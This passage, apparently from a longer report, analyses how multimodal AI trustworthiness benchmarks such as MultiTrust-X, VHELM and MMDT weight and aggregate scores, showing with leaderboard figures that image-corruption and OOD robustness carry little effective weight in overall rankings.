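| RESA training | 65.3 | 33.8 | 66.7 | 44.7 | 41.4 |
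| RESA training with FARECLIP | 69.7 | 76.0 | 59.8 | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| RESA training plus 10,000 general examples | 66.3 | 36.1 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 48.0 |
| The same with FARECLIP | 68.0 | 76.0 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

Training accounts for about 17 of the 21 points. The encoder adds about 4.4, and almost all of that comes from the adversarial sub-aspect.

The encoder's effect also depends on the model it is used with. It adds 1.8 points to the original model and 1.7 to the version trained with general examples. Privacy awareness rises by 9 points in one case and falls by 1 in another, so a single comparison would be misleading about a robust encoder's effect on privacy. OOD robustness falls more consistently, by 7 to 10 points in all three cases.

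The version with the best overall score has an OOD score of 59.8, about 14 points below the original and among the lowest on the leaderboard. Roughly half of that loss comes from the training and half from the encoder. A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose this version, although it is noticeably worse at handling unusual images.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning format contributes. Plain VLGuard training scores 67.4 overall, compared with 65.3 for RESA training without the new encoder, but only the VLGuard training included general examples (5,000 of them). Zhang and colleagues don't report VLGuard with FARECLIP, which might have matched RESA. They also swapped the encoder only after training, so the language model was never trained on FARECLIP's output. Training the two together might recover some of the lost visual detail.

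## How much weight corruption gets in overall scores

Corrupted photographs have no weight in the overall scores of MultiTrust-X and VHELM, because neither suite tests them. Sketches, paintings and sensor images do count, but they influence the ranking less than their share of the formula suggests. For example, RESA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness by 14 points. That drop took only 1.4 points off the model's overall score, which still rose by 21 points.

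### The share in the formula

A test's nominal weight is its share of the formula for the composite score. MultiTrust-X averages ten sub-aspects, so each has a nominal weight of 10%. On the leaderboard published by Zhang and colleagues, for example, GLM-4V-9B's ten scores add up to 638.96, and its overall score is their average, 63.90.

The three OOD tasks also seem to count equally. InstructBLIP scored 88.7 on stylised images, 41.8 on sensor images and 91.7 on unusually worded sentences. These scores average 74.07, and its published OOD score is 74.08. The two image tasks therefore have a nominal weight of about 6.7% between them, and the text task has 3.3%. Weather pictures, the closest thing in the suite to image corruption, make up a sixth of the stylised images, or about 0.6% of the total weight. An average model that failed on all of them would lose half a point from its overall score.

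VHELM ranks models by their mean win rate over 21 datasets, which it seems to weight equally. A simple average of the win rates for the May version of GPT-4o, counting a tie as half a win, is about 0.79, and *VHELM* reports 0.793. Unicorn, which contains sketches and uncommon photographs, therefore has a nominal weight of 4.8%. VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people, has the same weight, though VHELM classifies it under visual perception.

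VHELM's overall ranking counts by dataset, so dimensions with more datasets get more weight. Thirteen of the 21 datasets belong to perception, knowledge or reasoning, which means 62% of the ranking is about general ability. Robustness has Unicorn and a share of Bingo. Averaging the nine dimensions instead would give robustness 11%, but Unicorn would be one of four robustness tests, so its own weight would fall to 2.8%.

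The weight of corruption is harder to determine for the suites that do corrupt images. In the main text of their paper, Xu and colleagues report MMDT's six dimensions separately and give no overall score. If the six were averaged equally, corrupted photographs would get about 8.3% of the weight, since they make up half of one dimension. In REVAL, corruption would get 6.7% if the five groups of topics were weighted equally, as were the three topics under robustness.

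| Suite | Rule for the overall score | Closest test to image corruption | Its nominal weight | Weight of corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTrust-X | Mean of ten sub-aspects | Stylised and sensor images | 6.7% | 0 |
| VHELM | Mean win rate over 21 datasets | Unicorn | 4.8% | 0 |
| MMDT | None in the main text | Corrupted photographs | – | 8.3% if its six dimensions counted equally |

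Averaging MMDT's results would first require a common scale. Most of its tests report a percentage, but its individual unfairness score uses a different scale, on which lower is better. Seven image generators score between 2.2 and 2.9 on it, and DALL·E 2 scores 13.8. Rescaling between the best and worst scores would leave the seven close together, so the test would lower DALL·E 2's average but barely separate the rest of them.

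### The share in the ranking

Suppose an exam has two papers worth 50% each. Everyone scores between 70 and 72 on the first, but scores on the second range from 20 to 90. The second paper almost entirely determines the class ranking, although both have the same nominal weight.

The effective weight of a test is the share of the differences between models' composite scores that the test accounts for. If $x_i$ is the score on test $i$, $w_i$ its nominal weight and $S=\sum_i w_i x_i$ the composite score, then the effective weight is:

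$$e_i=\frac{w_i\,\text{Cov}(x_i,S)}{\text{Var}(S)}=w_i\,r_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_S}$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation between the test and the composite, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the test's scores across models, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the composite. The effective weights add up to 1 because the composite's variance is the weighted sum of each test's covariance with the composite. A test gets little effective weight if the models score about the same on it, or if its scores correlate weakly with the rest of the suite.

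The table shows the result for four of MultiTrust-X's sub-aspects. The figures are calculated from the leaderboard and do not come from the paper. The last column leaves out the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Sub-aspect | Nominal weight | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation with overall score | Effective weight, 30 models | Effective weight, 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 10% | 5.4 | 0.53 | 3% | 4% |
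| Adversarial robustness | 10% | 13.5 | 0.68 | 9% | 12% |
| Protection against privacy leakage | 10% | 23 | 0.79 | 18% | 11% |
| Resistance to jailbreaking | 10% | 21 | 0.88 | 19% | 19% |

For OOD robustness, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.53 × 5.4 / 10.1, or about 3%. The figure is low mainly because models' OOD scores vary little. A model one standard deviation better than average on OOD inputs gains half a point overall, while the same relative lead on jailbreaking adds two points. Part of the 3% comes from the text task, so the images alone probably account for less.

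Removing OOD robustness from the average barely changes the MultiTrust-X leaderboard. Five pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and no model moves more than one position. If jailbreaking is removed instead, about 20 of the 30 models move, and MiniGPT-4-L2 falls three places. The overall ranking alone therefore gives readers almost no information about how models cope with unusual images.

Effective weights depend on which models are tested. Privacy leakage has an effective weight of 18% with all 30 models but 11% without the four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those four widen the spread of leakage scores because they score above 80 and no other model exceeds 70. OOD robustness has the lowest effective weight either way, so its rank is more reliable than its exact percentage.

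Tests that measure similar things also raise each other's effective weights. The jailbreaking and leakage tests both give higher scores to models that refuse readily. Together they account for more than a third of the differences in the overall score, although their combined nominal weight is 20%.

REVAL's corruption test would cause a similar problem. Its clean and corrupted scores are almost the same, so a composite that included both would count clean perception twice. Using the drop in accuracy instead would avoid this, but the test could then have a negative effective weight if the models with the best overall scores also lost the most accuracy, as some strong models did on Bench-C.

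The formula for effective weight only measures differences between models, so a test with a low effective weight can still be important. In MMDT, seven models lost 13 points on average when the photographs were corrupted. If every model had lost exactly 13 points, the loss would not have affected any ranking, but users with dirty lenses would still notice it.

### Where a new corruption test would go

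The place of a test in the hierarchy can matter as much as its results. GPT-4V leads GPT-4o on the MultiTrust-X leaderboard, with 78.3 to 76.6. On MMDT's corrupted photographs, GPT-4o did much better, with 50.6% to 34.2%. Suppose that MultiTrust-X adopted those two results. (This is only an illustration, because the two suites may have tested different versions of the models.)

If corruption became a fourth OOD task, it would have a nominal weight of 2.5%, and GPT-4V would still lead by 1.3 points. If it became an eleventh sub-aspect, its weight would be 9.1%, and the two models would be level at about 74.3. The test's classification therefore determines whether a 16-point difference on corrupted photographs eliminates GPT-4V's lead.

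Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, examined the effect of such grouping in HELM. HELM's ranking used 16 core scenarios, some of which combined several datasets. Benchmarks usually combine datasets because they test the same skill and shouldn't count several times. But datasets in the same scenario did not rank the models more similarly than datasets in different ones. When Perlitz and colleagues drew new random selections of HELM's datasets, the chance of a swap between two leading models was 22% with the grouping and 14% when each dataset counted separately.

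They suggest computing the overall score from the individual datasets and reporting the grouped scores alongside it. That would keep a corruption test from being lost within OOD robustness. But it would also encourage suite builders to add whatever kind of dataset is easiest to find, as VHELM's 13 ability datasets suggest.

Using a tenth of the examples per scenario gave nearly the same ranking in HELM, but dropping whole datasets made the ranking much less reliable. A suite that can run only a fixed number of examples could therefore shorten its existing tests to make room for corrupted photographs. It would still have to keep enough questions to measure a drop of a few points, which takes more data than a rough ranking does.

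### Counting wins

The mean win rate avoids the problem of unequal spread. For $M$ models and $K$ tests, model $i$ gets:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbf{1}[x_{ik}>x_{jk}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[x_{ik}=x_{jk}]\Big)$$

where $x_{ik}$ is model $i$'s score on test $k$. The best model on a test gets 1 and the worst gets 0, whether they are two points apart or sixty. If there are no ties, every test has the same spread, and its effective weight depends only on how well it agrees with the other tests. An OOD test with tightly bunched scores would have more influence here than in an average.

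But this method ignores the size of each lead. On MMDT's corrupted photographs, CogVLM scored 50.8%, GPT-4o 50.6% and Llama 3.2 41.9%. CogVLM's lead of about one question over GPT-4o would earn the same credit as GPT-4o's lead of almost nine points over Llama 3.2.

The result of a comparison between two models can also depend on a third. Suppose that a suite has one test with clean images and one with corrupted images, and that model A scores 80 and 40 on them while model B scores 79 and 70. Each wins once, so they tie at 0.5. Now add a third model:

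| Models in the test | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C (clean 79.5, corrupted 30) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A, B and D (clean 70, corrupted 60) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

C scores between A and B on clean images, so A beats it on both tests and B beats it only on corrupted images. D scores between them on corrupted images, so B beats it on both tests and A beats it only on clean images. Adding C or D doesn't change how A and B perform. A plain average would give A 60 points and B 74.5 in all three cases, which seems a much better description of two models that are nearly equal on clean images and 30 points apart on corrupted ones.

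Voting theorists know this weakness well. Perlitz and colleagues describe the mean win rate as a variant of the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets points for every rival ranked below it. In a benchmark, the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that a third candidate shouldn't change the order of the other two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when benchmarks can avoid this result. Some of its experiments use sets of models that differ by only one or two members to see how adding a model changes the pattern of rankings.

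Perlitz and colleagues found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM's results for 37 models could change which model came first. They concluded that it was "pointless" to discuss HELM's top model.

VHELM's published scores contain similar oddities. Its safety test, MM-SafetyBench, measures the share of toxic answers. That share is zero for most of the 22 models and at most 0.3% for the others, yet the test counts as much as any other. GPT-4 Turbo gave toxic answers 0.1% of the time, so it loses to every model that gave none. Its mean win rate is 0.679, which puts it fifth overall. If it had given no toxic answers, its win rate on this test would have risen from about 0.12 to 0.60 and its mean win rate to about 0.70, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fourth place.

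Unicorn also accounts for the whole gap between the third- and fourth-ranked models, the April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.720) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.700). Gemini beats 17 of the other 21 models on Unicorn and Claude beats about eight, which makes a difference of 0.02 in their overall scores. In MultiTrust-X, OOD robustness has twice Unicorn's nominal weight but rarely affects neighbouring models this much.

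HELM's maintainers dropped the mean win rate on a later leaderboard. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) instead ranks 22 language models by their mean score on five tests. They made the change because the mean win rate depends on the set of models and tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) also reports mean scores.

VHELM will probably keep the old measure, since Stanford CRFM plans no new features while HELM is in maintenance mode. Switching would also require a way to combine VHELM's percentages with its ratings from 1 to 5. HELM Capabilities rescaled its one test rated from 1 to 10 so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. If models rarely get ratings near either end, their rescaled scores fall in a narrow range, which lowers the test's effective weight.

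The mean score also brings back the problem of unequal spread. Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score on the mathematics test Omni-MATH. Other models came first on the other four tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best on two of them, was second overall with 0.674. With five tests, a gap of 0.005 in the mean corresponds to 2.5 percentage points on a single test, so a slightly lower mathematics score would have put Gemini second. Adding another model to the comparison would have changed the leader only if that model had a higher mean score than Gemini.

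### Image corruption in current rankings

Newer rankings seem to give image corruption no more weight than the older suites do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index, version 5.0.1, that combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. None of the nine appears to test degraded images. The index is mainly text-based, although some tests include images for the models that accept them. The company measures visual reasoning separately and has a dedicated page for MMMU-Pro, the set of exam questions that Saxena and colleagues corrupted in VLM-RobustBench.

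The OpenVLM Leaderboard, a ranking specifically for multimodal models, uses established benchmarks such as MMBench, MMMU and TextVQA. These test perception, reasoning and reading on ordinary images, so a model could do well on all of them and still misread a blurred sign.

The Artificial Analysis index also shows that nominal weights are editorial decisions. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave agents and general tasks 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each. Version 5.0.1 has four somewhat different categories at 25% each, so coding's weight rose from 20% to 25%. The company may have good reasons for the change, but a reader who compares a model's totals across the two versions can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

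### The case for one number

An overall score helps people choose between models. The MultiTrust-X leaderboard has 300 sub-aspect scores, and a hospital choosing one model can't use them all equally. Someone has to decide how many points of privacy are worth a point of robustness. If the suite's designers don't set these weights, each reader will, probably less carefully, and developers will quote whichever score makes their own model look best.

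Averaging also cancels some of the random error in the individual tests, so an overall score can be more stable than the scores it combines. Averaging helps less when the tests have systematic faults. If several of them reward a model for refusing everything, averaging their scores preserves that error.

Developers may also concentrate on whatever raises the total score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more public models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, tended to have higher top scores. This doesn't prove that they tuned their models to the leaderboard, since large companies can afford both more models and better ones. But developers do have an incentive to tune their models to MultiTrust-X. A 60-point gain on jailbreaking, which VLGuard's small dataset achieved for LLaVA-1.5-7B, adds six points to the total, while making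 the model better at reading blurred photographs adds nothing.

A well-designed overall score could use the same incentive to make robustness worth improving. Its designers would have to choose the weights for that purpose and check the effective weights, since a score with a nominal weight of 10% can have an effective weight of 3%. They could also standardise the scores, dividing each by its spread, so that OOD robustness could affect the ranking as much as jailbreaking. But standardising enlarges noise as well as real differences. In REVAL, most models' scores changed by less than a point when the images were corrupted, and standardising those changes would turn them into large leads and deficits.

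### The case for a profile

In HELM, Liang and colleagues report many scores per model and leave combining them to later work. They argue that no single ranking is correct because models make different trade-offs. For example, an organisation that wants to run a model on mobile phones should give efficiency more weight than others do.

Models with similar overall scores in MultiTrust-X can differ widely on individual aspects. GLM-4V-9B and Qwen-VL-Plus score 63.9 and 63.5 overall. But GLM-4V-9B scores 70.9 on adversarial robustness and 37.8 on bias and preference, while Qwen-VL-Plus scores 36.6 and 83.0, so the two are unlikely to be equally suitable for any given use.

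A profile still allows some comparisons. GPT-4V scores higher than Otter on all ten sub-aspects, so it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The weights matter for pairs such as GLM-4V-9B and Qwen-VL-Plus, where a user should look at the separate scores anyway.

Perlitz and colleagues also advise benchmark builders to avoid combining scores from distinct phenomena where possible. Some of their reasons are specific to HELM's formula, but the general point applies here. A robustness score that combines sketches, brain scans and unusually worded sentences is already a composite before it is averaged with privacy, so a user who cares about camera blur needs a separate result for blur.

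A report can give both a total and category scores. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model results shows the Artificial Analysis total beside its four category scores. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A scientist and an office manager could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from those category scores, and the total wouldn't help either of them.

### Judging a model by its worst score

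In an average, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. This is unacceptable for some uses. For example, good protection of private data doesn't help a driver whose car relies on a model that fails in fog. An evaluator could instead rank models by their lowest score, or require a minimum score on every dimension.

Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind in a test with long documents, where a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for that task. A model that meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time would pass only 35% of tasks if its errors were independent.

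Ranking the models in MultiTrust-X by their lowest sub-aspect score changes the order at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first with 58.5, followed by GPT-4o (56.1), GPT-4V (55.9) and Claude 3 (52.0). GPT-4V, which leads the ordinary ranking, drops to third, though the gaps are small. No other model scores at least 50 on every sub-aspect.

For all four, adversarial robustness is the lowest score, so it alone would determine their order. OOD robustness isn't the lowest score for any of the 30 models, partly because the image-description task is lenient, with an average accuracy of 88%. Under this rule it would therefore have no influence, compared with 3% in the average. Taking the minimum penalizes models for their scores on the lowest-scoring tests, and those scores can be low just because the questions are hard.

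MMDT's results show this more clearly. The table combines three MMDT dimensions, with OOD robustness measured only on corrupted photographs. The mean and minimum are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Hallucination test (%) | Adversarial images (%) | Corrupted photographs (%) | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.6 | 90.0 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| CogVLM | 35.1 | 86.5 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
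| Llama 3.2 | 44.6 | 84.4 | 41.9 | 57.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4V | 42.2 | 85.3 | 34.2 | 53.9 | 34.2 |
| InternVL2 | 34.8 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 52.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.0 | 83.4 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| LLaVA | 31.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 46.9 | 31.4 |

Each model's lowest score is for either corruption (Llama 3.2 and GPT-4V) or hallucination (the other five). GPT-4V ranks fourth by mean score but sixth by minimum score. Adversarial images never set the minimum, even for LLaVA, which does far worse on them than the other models. Xu and colleagues on the MMDT team chose the hallucination and corruption questions partly because other models had failed them. With easier questions, a different dimension could have set the minimum.

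A fixed minimum makes more sense when the threshold comes from outside the benchmark. An evaluator could ask people to read the same blurred signs and require a model to come close to their accuracy, or require it to keep 90% of its clean accuracy under each type of corruption. The evaluator would still have to choose the severity of the corruption and the percentage. But the test would no longer depend on how much the models differed from each other, and all of them could fail it.
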